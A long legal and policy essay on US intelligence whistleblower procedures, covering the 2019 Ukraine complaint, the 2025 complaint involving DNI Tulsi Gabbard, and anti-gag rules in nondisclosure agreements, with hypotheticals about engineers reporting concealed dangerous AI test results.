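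The office also argued that an inspector general's job is limited to "watch[ing] the watchers". In its view, Atkinson could examine whether the DNI was dealing properly with foreign election interference, but he could not investigate the interference itself. A federal appeals court had similarly held that the Transportation Department's inspector general overstepped by joining a routine agency investigation.

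The office accepted that misconduct by outsiders can sometimes be an urgent concern, such as when someone conspires with an intelligence employee or defrauds an intelligence agency.

The office therefore concluded that the whole procedure did not apply. Each step depends on the one before, so if the complaint was not an urgent concern, Atkinson had nothing to send under the statute and Maguire had nothing to forward. In the office's view, a possible crime outside the intelligence community should be referred to the Justice Department. DeVine reports that the office had already referred the complaint to the department's Criminal Division, which closed the matter that month after finding no campaign finance violation.

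The office's interpretation of "intelligence activity" is plausible. Intelligence agencies monitor almost every foreign threat, so Atkinson's broader interpretation would let employees report many things that have little to do with the agencies' own conduct. The referral is harder to defend as a substitute for telling Congress. According to the complainant, Trump had asked for Ukrainian investigators to meet Attorney General William Barr, whose department would now consider the allegation.

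The distinction could also matter for classified AI tests. Suppose a White House adviser asks a developer to hide a dangerous result from government testers, and an engineer working for an NSA contractor finds out. She could argue that this is an urgent concern if the NSA is running the test, because the adviser may have helped to defraud an intelligence agency. Although the danger would be the same if a civilian department were running the test, the office's reasoning would probably exclude her complaint.

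### The complainant's lack of a route to Congress

The complainant could not go directly to the committees, because Atkinson had done his part correctly and so neither condition for the direct route was met. In a letter of 13 September, Jason Klitenic, general counsel of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2019), also argued that the direct route could never apply to a complaint that fell outside the definition of an urgent concern.

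In a letter to the House committee's leaders, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (2019) wrote that the DNI had previously sent Congress complaints that his office had decided were not urgent concerns. Atkinson had also told Maguire in August that the statute required the DNI to forward such complaints, which is the literal reading of the 2001 amendment. A weaker complaint might therefore have reached Congress, while this one, which Atkinson had accepted as an urgent concern, was being withheld.

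Klitenic replied that he knew of no comparable earlier case. This complaint described "confidential and potentially privileged communications" by people outside the intelligence community, and he said the DNI had no authority to release those on his own.

### How Congress learned of the complaint

Atkinson disagreed with the Justice Department but considered himself bound by its conclusion, so he did not give the committees the complaint. He could still tell them that he had an unresolved dispute with the DNI, because he had a separate duty to report such disputes.

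On 9 September he wrote to Adam Schiff, the House committee's Democratic chairman, and Devin Nunes, its senior Republican. He told them that his office had received a complaint on 12 August, that he had found it urgent and credible, and that Maguire had not forwarded it. He did not say what it was about. The next day Schiff (2019) accused Maguire of withholding a protected disclosure "contrary to your express obligations under the law". The committee issued a subpoena on 13 September.

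Atkinson kept asking Maguire for permission to tell the committees at least the general subject of the allegation, but Maguire did not grant it. On 17 September Atkinson formally reported that the two had reached an impasse (Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, 2019). He could say only that the allegation concerned one of the DNI's most important responsibilities to the American people.

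On 24 September the complainant's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, gave Maguire formal notice that his client intended to contact Congress, as Schiff (2019) acknowledged the same day. On 25 September the White House released its record of the call, and Maguire sent the complaint to the committees, 44 days after the complainant filed it and 23 days after the statutory deadline. The complaint led to Trump's first impeachment.

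In October the Office of Legal Counsel (2019) cited this outcome as evidence that its opinion had left Congress with a way to find out about the complaint. It said that Atkinson's notice, which Maguire had supported, began negotiations that "led directly to the President's decision to release" the documents. This argument has some merit, because Atkinson could report the legal dispute without winning it, and a committee that knows a complaint exists can demand it.

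But the committee could only demand the complaint. A different chairman, particularly one from the President's own party, might not have issued a subpoena, and Trump could have fought the subpoena in court for months. Congress learned that it was missing something because of the duty to report disputes, but that duty did not require anyone to hand over the complaint.

### The inspectors general object

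Inspectors general elsewhere in the government saw the opinion as a threat to their own offices. An Office of Legal Counsel opinion doesn't set a precedent as a court ruling does, but the executive branch treats it as binding, according to Talking Points Memo's *Inspectors General Bash DOJ Handling Of Ukraine Whistleblower’s Complaint*. On 22 October, CIGIE (2019), the council to which federal inspectors general belong, told the office in a letter that it had "effectively overruled" Atkinson. The Justice Department's own inspector general, Michael Horowitz, wrote the letter. More than 50 inspectors general signed it, Techdirt reported.

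Euronews (2019) quotes the letter's main points. The inspectors general first argued that the DNI was responsible for assessing foreign election interference and so must be able to review what caused it. The Office of Legal Counsel answered three days later that they had confused a subject the DNI cares about with an activity the DNI supervises.

The inspectors general also argued that another allegation, which Atkinson had not relied on, could be an urgent concern in itself. The complainant said that White House lawyers had put the transcript of the call on a computer system reserved for highly classified intelligence, and that some officials considered this an abuse of the system. This allegation seems to fit the definition better than the call does, because it was at least about an intelligence system. The office replied that nobody had identified a rule against storing the transcript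 there, and that Maguire had testified that the White House's handling of it was outside his authority.

The question of who decides mattered more than either of these points. The inspectors general wrote that the law did not let an agency head or anyone else "second-guess an IG's good faith determination". They also argued, according to emptywheel, that the opinion departed from Congress's intent, and cited support from Senators Mark Warner and Chuck Grassley. Grassley later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

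The office answered that the statute let the inspector general decide only whether a complaint "appears credible". On its reading, neither Atkinson nor Maguire had final authority to decide whether a complaint was an urgent concern, so each had to check for himself that the statute applied.

The opinion was a reasonable reading of the statute, but it produced a bad procedure. If both officials must agree that a complaint qualifies, one with a reason to suppress it can do so by disagreeing. No court could review the decision, so the opinion gave agency heads back much of the power to withhold complaints, which Porter Goss had removed from his bill.

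### Protection from reprisal and exposure

Atkinson worried that the opinion had also weakened the complainant's protection from reprisal. The ban on reprisal in the ICIG's statute covers complaints about activities within the DNI's authority, and the Justice Department had concluded that this complaint was not about such activities. Maguire personally promised to protect the complainant, but Atkinson told the committees that this was no substitute for legally enforceable protection.

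The Office of Legal Counsel replied that it had not interpreted any ban on reprisal, and that broader bans might apply anyway. Title VI, for example, applies whether or not the DNI has authority over the subject of the report. The office is probably right about that, but Title VI usually leaves the remedy to the head of the agency, so the complainant still had reason to worry.

The more immediate danger for the complainant was being identified. They had asked Atkinson not to reveal their name, and the law generally barred him from doing so without their consent. The name is also exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act.

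DeVine explains that these rules bind only the inspector general. They do not prevent journalists or members of Congress from publishing a complainant's name if they learn it. The Privacy Act offers some further protection by restricting what agencies may release from their records about individuals, and another law protects the identities of undercover officers. Neither law gives complainants a general right to stay anonymous.

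Trump called for the complainant to be unmasked, according to Techdirt. Some news outlets published a name that autumn. At the impeachment trial in January 2020, Chief Justice John Roberts refused to read aloud a question from Senator Rand Paul because it contained that name. In the Project On Government Oversight's *Former Intelligence Community Inspectors General*, a group of former officials defended the complaint process and the need to protect a whistleblower's identity.

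Once the complaint was public, readers could also search it for clues to the whistleblower's identity. Atkinson's letter confirmed that the whistleblower had official access to certain information and expertise in the subject, and few people would fit that description. Similarly, if an AI engineer's complaint described a test that only five people had worked on, her colleagues could probably guess that she had filed it even if the inspector general revealed nothing.

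A Senate proposal in the Congressional Record (2022) would have treated disclosing a whistleblower's identity as reprisal. In March 2024, DeVine still listed as open questions whether complainants should have a right to anonymity and what they could do if someone exposed them. A ban on reprisal would do little to stop outsiders from exposing a whistleblower, since it normally applies to the people who control the whistleblower's job or clearance.

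### Atkinson's dismissal

On 3 April 2020, two months after the Senate acquitted him, Trump told the intelligence committees that he was removing Atkinson as inspector general because he no longer had the fullest confidence in him. The law requires 30 days' notice, which gives Congress time to object while the inspector general is still at work, but the administration put Atkinson on leave immediately.

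Trump made his reasons fairly clear the next day, when he told reporters that Atkinson had done a terrible job and criticised him for taking the complaint to Congress. Atkinson said he found it hard not to think that he had lost the President's confidence by carrying out his legal duties.

The bans on reprisal did not protect Atkinson, since they cover people who report wrongdoing to an inspector general. The President can remove an inspector general at his discretion, subject only to the notice to Congress. Trump dismissed a larger group of inspectors general in 2025. Officials who receive complaints about the President, and people deciding whether to make them, now have to consider what happened to Atkinson.

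### What Congress changed in 2022

Congress settled the argument between Atkinson and Maguire in the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022. The U.S. Code provides that, "within the executive branch," an agency inspector general who receives a complaint has "sole authority" to determine whether it is an urgent concern. According to DeVine, Congress gave the ICIG the same authority.

If the Ukraine complaint arrived today, Maguire could not withhold it because he disagreed with Atkinson about the definition. The Office of Legal Counsel could still argue that a diplomatic call is not an "intelligence activity", a term that remains in the statute, but Atkinson would decide whether the complaint met the definition.

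The amendment does not address executive privilege, the other reason for withholding the complaint in 2019. Klitenic's letter shows that presidents of both parties have firmly claimed a constitutional power to control the disclosure of certain classified information. When Bill Clinton signed the 1998 act, he said it did not limit that power. In 2010, commenting on the bill that created the ICIG, the Obama administration wrote that giving intelligence employees "unilateral discretion to disclose classified information to Congress" would be unconstitutional.

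If the President has a constitutional power to withhold a whistleblower complaint as privileged, Congress cannot remove it by amending a statute. The Office of Legal Counsel did not decide in 2019 whether he has that power, because it could dispose of the complaint on other grounds, and no court had to decide after Trump released the documents. The amendment rules out those other grounds, so a future administration that wants to withhold a complaint will probably claim privilege instead. Its claim would be strongest when the complaint describes the President's own conversations, including any about whether to release a dangerous AI model. The ICIG could report the dispute, and the committees would then have to negotiate or sue.

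Sole authority also makes an inspector general's mistakes harder to correct. If the ICIG finds a complaint credible but wrongly decides that it is not an urgent concern, nobody else in the executive branch can now overrule that decision. On Klitenic's reading, the complainant could not go directly to the committees either, because that route is open only to urgent concerns. DeVine reads the 1998 act as letting complainants inform the committees even when officials decide that a complaint is not urgent. The 2022 amendment does not resolve this disagreement.

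## The 2025 complaint about the Director of National Intelligence

Since 2022, DNIs have been unable to block a complaint by arguing that it is not an urgent concern. But a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, who became DNI in 2025, took more than eight months to reach Congress, compared with 44 days for the Ukraine complaint. The acting ICIG had not found the Gabbard complaint credible, so the complainant had to approach the intelligence committees directly. Before doing so, the complainant was legally required to get security guidance from Gabbard.

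### The allegations and the June findings

In mid-April 2025 an intelligence employee, who remains anonymous, sent the ICIG's office a one-page complaint. In Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), the employee's lawyers say the page left out the most restricted intelligence because their client did not know who would read it. They say investigators then asked for the evidence, and the employee completed the submission on 21 May. The ICIG's office treats that as the filing date.

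Christopher Fox, who became ICIG that October, summarised two allegations in a letter to the intelligence committees on 2 February 2026. The complainant alleged that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report for political purposes, and that an agency's general counsel's office had failed to report a potential crime to the Justice Department, also for political purposes. The Associated Press identified the lawyers as Gabbard's, but in the letter, as quoted by Whistleblower Aid, Fox referred only to "the responsible IC element". Gabbard's office denied any wrongdoing.

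The intelligence report is still secret. According to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*, the complaint partly concerned an intercepted call in which two foreign nationals discussed Iran and someone close to President Trump. News organisations have not been able to check this against the complaint.

Tamara Johnson, a career official, was acting ICIG when the complaint arrived. On 4 June she decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but that she could not determine whether they appeared credible. After receiving new evidence, she concluded on 9 June that the first allegation did not appear credible and that she still could not assess the second. Her office closed the case that month without investigating further, according to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong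 delay* (2026).

The complainant could still go to Congress after either finding. A complainant can go there directly whenever the ICIG "does not find credible" a complaint, whether the inspector general disbelieves it or cannot decide. Fox accepted in his letter that the 9 June finding had not changed the complainant's rights.

The lawyers say their client learned of that finding only from Fox's letter, eight months later. If so, the ICIG's office probably broke the rule requiring it to tell a complainant about each action within three days. The complainant also lost an early chance to respond to the new evidence. In February, the lawyers still did not know what that evidence contained.

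### Eight months without guidance

On 6 June the complainant told the ICIG's office that they intended to contact the committees, and asked for the DNI's guidance. The following timeline draws on Fox's account, as CBS News reports it, the lawyers' chronology, and a later letter from two members of Congress.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 June 2025 | The ICIG's acting counsel asks Charles Newman, the acting general counsel in the DNI's office, for guidance. |
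| June onwards | The ICIG's office repeats the request at least monthly. It also seeks clearance for the DNI's lawyers to read the complaint. |
| 1 October | A government shutdown begins and lasts 43 days. |
| Late October | Fox takes office and gains access to the complaint. |
| 21 November | The complainant's lawyers write to Gabbard through the ICIG, with copies to both committees. |
| 1 December | Jack Dever, the new general counsel in the DNI's office, is able to read the complaint. |
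| 4 December | Fox and Dever raise it with Gabbard. She says nobody had told her that guidance was outstanding, and promises to provide it as soon as possible. |
| 30 January 2026 | Gabbard sends Fox guidance on delivering the complaint. |

Some delay was reasonable, partly because a lawyer cannot sensibly advise on handling a document he is not cleared to read. Fox wrote that the intelligence behind the complaint was the most sensitive his office had ever received in an urgent concern case. Only one earlier complaint, in 2020, had been sensitive enough for the office to hand-carry to Congress.

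The shutdown accounts for only 43 of the 238 days between the request and the guidance. The phrase "complexity in the classification" in Fox's letter does not adequately explain a clearance problem that lasted from June to December. Former intelligence officials told NBC News that agencies usually resolve such security questions in days or weeks, according to Newser's *More Emerges on Complaint Against Gabbard*.

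Gabbard blamed the complainant for putting highly sensitive intelligence in the complaint instead of only referring to it. The complainant's lawyers reply that the original page contained none, and that investigators asked for the rest. If they are right, a complainant can follow Gabbard's advice and still end up with a file that few people are allowed to read. The advice is still good, because it could let an inspector general at least tell Congress about a complaint without waiting for special clearances. An AI engineer reporting a suppressed test, for example, could give the test's name and date but leave out the attack method that the model discovered.

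Gabbard may well not have known about the request before December, since the known requests went to her lawyers and the November letter went through the ICIG. According to Reuters' *Gabbard Rejects Claims She Withheld Whistleblower Complaint from Congress* (2026), she said she took "immediate action" once she learned of it on 4 December. However, she did not issue guidance until 57 days later.

Dever explained part of that wait on 4 December, when he told Fox that guidance would follow a White House Counsel review for a possible claim of executive privilege. This reason is harder to justify than the clearance problem, because security guidance concerns how to pass information safely to the committees, whereas executive privilege concerns whether they may have it. A president might have a constitutional argument for withholding the information, but he could make it openly while the DNI answered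 the complainant.

### What Congress saw

Fox took the complaint to Congress on the evening of 2 February, the day *The Wall Street Journal* revealed that it existed. He showed it only to the Gang of Eight and some of their staff, and they had to hand it back after reading it. Dever said they could not take notes. Fox also gave them Johnson's two memos.

The four committee leaders divided by party. Representative Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House committee, called the complaint an attempt to smear Gabbard and agreed with what he described as Johnson's finding that it was not credible. Senator Tom Cotton, his Senate counterpart, took the same view. Bertrand (2026) reports in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* that Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, had "ongoing concerns about both the contents and the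 delay". Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said he thought the delay was an effort to bury the complaint.

Crawford overstated the official findings. Johnson had rejected only the first allegation and never decided whether the claim about the unreported crime was credible. Crawford also said that Fox had reached "the same conclusion" as Johnson, but in the passage CBS News quotes from Fox's letter, Fox wrote that the allegations did not meet the definition of an urgent concern, which even a true complaint can fail to meet.

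None of the four could test the allegations properly. Warner said the complaint was heavily redacted (Klepper, 2026, *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*). When members asked for the underlying intelligence report, the DNI's office refused to provide an unredacted copy "due to the assertion of executive privilege", according to a letter from Warner and Himes dated 24 February (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026, *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint*).

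Warner and Himes called the claim of executive privilege unprecedented for an intelligence report and asked whether the President had made it himself. Executive privilege usually protects deliberations between a president and his senior advisers. According to press reports that Warner and Himes could not confirm, the intelligence involved discussions about Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law. They argued that privilege could not apply because Kushner was not a senior administration official. The report may also have revealed something about the President's own deliberations, but Congress could not judge that without the document or an explanation.

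The complainant had asked to speak to the intelligence committees in person. On 3 February their lawyer Andrew Bakaj, who had also represented the 2019 complainant, wrote to Gabbard that they had received "zero guidance". In Whistleblower Aid's *Notice of Intent to Contact Congressional Intelligence Committees* (2026), he said he would give the committees an unclassified briefing if they received no guidance by 6 February. Bakaj was eligible for Top Secret information and asked for access to the material in this case. Rubin (2025) reports in *Whistleblower attorney sues Trump administration to restore revoked security clearance* that Trump revoked the clearances of Bakaj's colleague Mark Zaid and more than a dozen other people in March 2025.

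Dever replied that the delivery to the Gang of Eight had satisfied the requirements for notifying Congress, and that the complainant could tell Congress only that a complaint existed. According to Newsday, his office warned that Bakaj or his client could face criminal charges if they improperly revealed classified material in the briefing. Bakaj instead wrote to the committees about his attempts to get guidance and asked the DNI again for guidance.

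Dever treated telling Congress that a complaint exists as the complainant's only right. The direct route also allowed the complainant to give the committees the substance of the complaint, and delivering a redacted copy to eight members was no substitute for that. Dever's argument for limiting the audience was stronger, because intelligence of this kind would ordinarily reach Congress only through oral briefings to the Gang of Eight. But Gabbard could have put that limit in her guidance and let the complainant brief those eight members.

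On 24 February, Warner and Himes wrote that the complainant still had no guidance. Gabbard announced her resignation in May (ANI, *Investigation alleges external influence over Tulsi Gabbards political career*), and her last day was 18 June (Bolt, 2026, *Tulsi Gabbard Makes a Major Move On Her Last Day As DNI*). It is unclear whether the complainant had received guidance by then. If not, the duty to provide it passed to Gabbard's successor.

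### The 21-day dispute

Warner said the law had required Gabbard to send the complaint to Congress within 21 days, counting 14 days for the ICIG to assess it and seven for the DNI to forward it. Gabbard answered that the limit applied only to complaints an inspector general had found "both urgent AND apparently credible".

Read literally, the 2001 amendment requires the DNI to forward even complaints that the ICIG does not find credible. The ICIG must send a complaint to the DNI "upon making such a determination", which most naturally means a decision either way. Gabbard's claim that the matter must be urgent was stronger, since the procedure exists for urgent concerns, but Johnson had found that the allegations would be urgent if true.

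Gabbard's interpretation fits how officials appear to have used the procedure. Johnson's office told the complainant about the direct route, which would have been less important if the DNI had to forward the complaint anyway. The statute also does not cover the situation created by the 4 June finding, when Johnson had made no determination about credibility. Arguably, she had nothing to send until she rejected the first allegation on 9 June.

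Warner's interpretation has a different problem, because the DNI's seven days start when she receives the complaint from the ICIG, and Gabbard said she first saw it about two weeks before her statement of 7 February 2026. Johnson's office seems to have asked for guidance without sending her the complaint. If the statute required forwarding, the ICIG's office probably missed the first deadline, and Gabbard's seven days may not have begun until January.

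The starting date is uncertain too, because the ICIG's 14 days begin when the complainant confirms that they intend to report to Congress. If the complainant did so when completing the submission on 21 May, the full 21 days ended on 10 June. If only the notice of 6 June counts, they ended on 26 June. If Warner's interpretation is correct, Congress should have had the complaint before July in either case.

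Warner has the better reading of the text, but the missing guidance is the stronger criticism of Gabbard. Her office had a clear duty to provide it and had known about the request since June, but the law set no deadline, as Dever wrote. The complainant's lawyers conceded that he might be "technically correct" but argued that nobody could reasonably think the DNI had unlimited time.

The current statute supports Dever on this narrow point. A copy identified as PolicyRisk, last checked for updates on 11 November 2026, contains no deadline for guidance. The latest amendment it lists dates from December 2024, so Congress had not added a deadline by the time of that check.

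The lawyers threatened to sue if they did not receive guidance by 13 February. They would have had to overcome the statute's ban on judicial review of "an action taken by the Director". They could have argued that failing to give guidance is not an action, but a court might reasonably have treated the delay as part of the procedure that Congress had barred courts from reviewing.

An open-ended wait would be especially damaging when a complaint warns about a future event. Suppose an engineer at an NSA contractor reports that officials have hidden a classified test in which a frontier model disabled a simulated power grid. If the developer plans to release the model in three weeks and the DNI takes two months to issue the guidance, the complaint will arrive too late to prevent the release. This could happen even if the DNI missed no deadline and did not intend to obstruct anyone.

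### Fox's disagreement with Johnson

Fox told the committees that if a similar matter came before him, he would "likely determine" that it was not an urgent concern. But he treated Johnson's decision as binding and delivered the complaint. According to CBS News, he said that closing the case in June without further investigation undercut the idea that Congress needed prompt notice of it.

That is a weak reason by itself, because the legal definition depends on how serious the problem is, and the ICIG's own failure to investigate does not show that. Fox may have had better reasons in the classified file. The complainant's lawyers said their client understood the complaint differently from how Fox described it, which is an argument for letting the complainant explain it to the committees.

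The disagreement shows that the outcome of a complaint can depend on who holds the office when it arrives. Johnson's decision gave the complainant a right to approach Congress. If the same complaint had arrived after October, Fox would probably have ruled the other way, and under the 2022 amendment nobody else in the executive branch could have overruled him.

Fox's independence was already in question. He had been an aide to Gabbard, and the Senate confirmed him by 51 votes to 47, along party lines. In *Statement on National Security Agency Whistleblower Matter*, Greenblatt objected to Fox's appointment and to Gabbard's decision in May 2025 to place one of her advisers, Dennis Kirk, in the ICIG's office. According to a *Washington Post* article that the complainant's lawyers quote, Kirk arrived a few weeks after the complainant first contacted the office, and he continued to report to Gabbard.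 Gabbard's press secretary said Kirk was there as part of a transition team and had found evidence that the office was politicised.

No public evidence shows that Kirk influenced the findings on the complaint. Fox also did better than his critics might have expected. He pressed his former boss for guidance and delivered the complaint, though he would have rejected it himself. But a potential complainant cannot know in advance how an inspector general will behave, and may reasonably hesitate to bring an accusation against the DNI to one of her former advisers.

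### Inspectors general since January 2025

On January 24, 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. He did not give Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. Those dismissed included Mark Greenblatt at the Interior Department and Robert Storch at the Defense Department, whose office handles urgent concerns from NSA staff.

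Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled in *Storch v. Hegseth* that the dismissals had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate the inspectors general. She reasoned that Trump could give Congress the required notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. The ruling suggests that a president may face few consequences for ignoring the notice rule.

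A similar notice rule protects the ICIG on paper. In 2020, Trump put ICIG Michael Atkinson on leave during the 30-day notice period. The current statute generally bars a president from doing this unless he determines that the ICIG's presence in the workplace poses a threat.

In April 2026 Gabbard's office confirmed that it had made at least one criminal referral asking the Justice Department to investigate Atkinson and the 2019 complainant, according to The Standing's *DNI Gabbard sends DOJ criminal referrals targeting Trump-impeachment whistleblower* (2026). The site found no direct evidence of a crime in the supporting documents that the government released. A referral is not a charge, and prosecutors may take no action. But protections for jobs and clearances offer little help to former employees who have to pay lawyers to defend them in a criminal investigation.

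## Required whistleblower wording in government nondisclosure agreements, and its use in AI contracts

Since 2012, a permanent law has required intelligence employees' nondisclosure agreements to include an anti-gag statement that the agreement does not override their whistleblower rights. AI developers also have their staff sign confidentiality agreements, but no federal law requires those agreements to mention reports of dangers that break no law.

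### The fight over "classifiable"

In March 1983 a presidential directive required government and contractor employees to sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could see classified information. ISOO, the office that supervises the classification system, issued the agreement for government employees, Standard Form 189 (SF-189), that September. In *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreements*, testimony to Congress for the General Accounting Office, Rodrigues (1988) reported that about 2.5 million current and former employees had signed it by the end of 1987.

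The form covered information that was "classified or classifiable". A congressman quoted ISOO's director, Steven Garfinkel, as saying of "classifiable" that "arguably it could mean anything". An employee can check whether a document is marked classified but cannot know whether an official will classify it later. Critics feared that the government could penalise someone for disclosing unclassified information by classifying it afterwards.

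ISOO narrowed the definition of "classifiable" in December 1987. The term now covered only classified information that was unmarked, such as something a colleague said aloud, and information that met the standards for classification while an official was deciding whether to classify it. But most people who had signed the form probably never heard about the change.

Congress intervened the same month with a rider to the appropriations law for fiscal year 1988. The rider, Section 630, barred agencies from spending money on secrecy agreements that used the word "classifiable". ISOO told agencies a week later to stop using SF-189. Even so, 18 agencies reported that employees had signed about 43,000 copies between 22 December 1987 and the end of March 1988. The Defense Department did not tell its contractors to stop using their version until 22 March.

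Federal employees' unions had already sued. In May 1988 Judge Oliver Gasch of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the rider was unconstitutional because Congress had intruded on the President's powers. He then considered the form in *National Federation of Federal Employees v. United States* (1988) and held that "classifiable", without a definition, restricted more speech than national security required. He accepted ISOO's narrower definition, but ruled that the government could not penalise anyone for disclosing "classifiable" information until it had either sent that person the definition or told them that it had deleted the word.

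The American Foreign Service Association, which represents US diplomats, appealed the ruling on the rider to the Supreme Court. By the time the Court ruled, the government had replaced "classifiable" with ISOO's definition and notified current employees. In *American Foreign Service Association v. Garfinkel* (1989), the Court held that this made the dispute over the word moot for those employees. It set aside Gasch's ruling on the rider without deciding whether Congress may control the wording of the executive branch's secrecy agreements, and told him to decide that constitutional question only if he could not reconcile the rider with the forms.

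Standard Form 312 (SF-312) later replaced SF-189, and people with clearances still sign it.

### From a yearly rider to a permanent law

Congress re-enacted the rider for fiscal year 1989 in identical words, according to a Department of Justice brief. Over the following years, the rider changed from banning certain words to requiring others. The House text in the Congressional Record's *Treasury and General Government Appropriations Act, 2001* (2000) barred spending on any nondisclosure agreement that lacked a prescribed statement about whistleblower laws.

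A rider lapses unless Congress renews it. In a letter asking for the rider's return, POGO (2014) wrote that it had run from fiscal year 1988 to 2013 before Congress left it out of the next appropriations law. By then the requirement no longer depended on the rider, because the *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012* (2012) had made the statement permanent. Section 104 of the act adds the requirement to civil-service law, at section 2302(b)(13) of Title 5, and section 115 applies it to SF-312, Form 4414 (the agreement for especially restricted intelligence) and every other government nondisclosure agreement.

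### What the statement preserves

The statement begins by declaring that the agreement does not "supersede, conflict with, or otherwise alter" an employee's existing obligations, rights and liabilities in four areas.

| Area | What the statement preserves | What an employee might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Classified information | The existing rules on handling and reporting it | The statement does not authorise any new disclosure. |
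| Communications to Congress | Any legal right to contact Congress | Intelligence staff may need security guidance first. |
| Reports to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel | Reports of lawbreaking, mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | The Special Counsel cannot help most intelligence staff who suffer reprisal. |
| Any other whistleblower protection | Rights that the statement does not list, such as a civil servant's right to take some unclassified information to the press | She has to know about the right already. |

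A final sentence makes the relevant laws and executive orders part of the agreement and gives them priority over it.

The 2012 version named only inspectors general in the third area. Congress later added the Office of Special Counsel to the wording in Title 5, but section 115 still lacked it in a compilation current to June 2018. An agency that wants one form to satisfy both provisions would be sensible to use the longer Title 5 wording.

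The statement can mislead intelligence staff because it is brief. An NSA analyst who reads that her agreement does not affect "communications to Congress" might call a committee and describe a classified programme without following the procedure in the 1998 act. The 2012 act partly addresses this by requiring agencies to post the statement online with a list of the applicable laws and orders, but the analyst would still have to find the list and work out what the laws require.

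### What happens if an agency leaves it out

If an agreement omits the required statement, section 115 bars the government from enforcing it only "to the extent" that it is inconsistent with that statement. The rest of the agreement remains valid. The government could not use the agreement to punish an employee for a lawful report to an inspector general, but the omission would not excuse her if she gave classified documents to a newspaper.

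Section 104 adds a stronger sanction for most civil servants by making it a prohibited personnel practice to implement or enforce an agreement without the statement. The Office of Special Counsel can seek a correction, and the Merit Systems Protection Board can discipline the official responsible, with penalties that include dismissal, a ban of up to five years from federal employment, and a fine of up to $1,000.

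Including the required statement does not make an agreement enforceable if it forbids lawful reports. The Department of Justice's *Whistleblower Protection and Non-Disclosure Policies, Forms, or Agreements* says officials also may not enforce an agreement that restricts employees from reporting wrongdoing to Congress, the Special Counsel, an inspector general or an agency's internal investigators.

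By January 2017 the Special Counsel had obtained 33 corrective actions, according to the Office of Special Counsel's *OSC’s Enforcement of the Anti-Gag Order Provision in Whistleblower Law* (2017). It gives three examples:

- A Homeland Security supervisor emailed his staff telling them not to communicate with the inspector general's auditors, because "We need to have one voice." The department sent a revised email with the required wording and told staff that they could speak to the auditors.
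- At the Energy Department's Hanford site, an engineer reported that a contractor's poor work threatened public health. The Special Counsel's investigators found that employees on some projects had signed nondisclosure agreements without the statement, and the department agreed to notify them all of their rights.
- The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) disciplined two police officers for telling a Justice Department investigator about a supervisor's alleged misconduct. A FEMA directive had allowed them to report it only to the Homeland Security inspector general. The Special Counsel got FEMA to revise the directive and reversed the discipline.

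Most of the 33 cases ended with an agency correcting its wording, a modest result. The FEMA case shows that the provision can achieve more when the same office can also reverse a punishment. The rule also helps by covering informal orders. The Office of Special Counsel's *Nondisclosure Forms, Policies & Agreements* warns supervisors that an instruction not to disclose information can count as a policy, in which case it must include the statement.

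Intelligence agencies' nondisclosure agreements get less scrutiny. Section 115 covers them but names no office to enforce its requirements, and the Special Counsel's power comes from civil-service provisions that exclude the CIA, the NSA and several other agencies. In August 2026, nearly 14 years after the act, Wagner (2026) reported in *Watchdog* a finding that the NSA's agreements did not comply with whistleblower law.

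### A new dispute over unclassified information

In May 2026 the Office of Personnel Management proposed a secrecy agreement for federal employees that resembles SF-189 in its breadth. The draft form in *Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2026) would cover all "non-public, confidential, or proprietary information", including internal agency operations and documents about pending decisions. The office cites leaks that it says endangered immigration agents and soldiers. It says the form would create no new restrictions, would be optional for agencies, and would preserve lawful whistleblowing.

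The National Whistleblower Center's *Public Comment in Response to Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2026) argues that the draft omits language that section 2302(b)(13) requires. The group also objects that the draft does not tell employees about their right to give unclassified evidence of wrongdoing to the press. The statute does not require the draft to do so, since the anti-gag statement does not mention the press. But the omission could still matter. The office's notice lists Congress, inspectors general and "other designated individuals" as examples of lawful recipients, so an employee in Robert MacLean's position could easily conclude that she may not speak to a reporter.

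The office received more than 30,000 comments (Wagner, 2026, *Lawmakers, unions and civil society groups urge withdrawal of governmentwide NDA plan*). In November, two House Democrats introduced a bill to bar the use of federal funds for the plan (Wagner, 2026, *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge*). Congress used the same method against SF-189 in 1987.

### The weaker rule for outsiders in intelligence work

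Section 115 has a separate rule for people who take part in intelligence activities but do not work for the government. Their agreements may contain whatever provisions suit the activity, and need not include the anti-gag statement. The agreements must forbid unauthorised disclosure of classified information. They must also make clear that they do not bar disclosures to Congress, the Justice Department or an authorised official of an executive agency that are "essential to reporting a substantial violation of law", as long as the person protects intelligence sources and methods.

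This minimum wording omits dangers that involve no violation of law. Suppose an engineer at an AI developer works on an NSA contract and learns from a classified test that a model can disable hospital networks. Since 2018, federal law has protected her job if she reports a substantial and specific danger to the ICIG. But her secrecy agreement could lawfully mention only violations of law. If she relied on the agreement to learn her rights, she would probably conclude that she had none, because nobody had broken the law.

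### Rules for private employers' agreements

The anti-gag statement applies to the government's agreements. If the engineer also signs a confidentiality agreement with her employer, three other federal rules may limit that agreement.

Clause 52.203-19 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, adopted in 2017, bars government contractors from making their staff sign internal agreements that stop them from reporting waste, fraud or abuse on a government contract to federal investigators authorised to receive such reports. The clause leaves SF-312 and other government secrecy forms in force.

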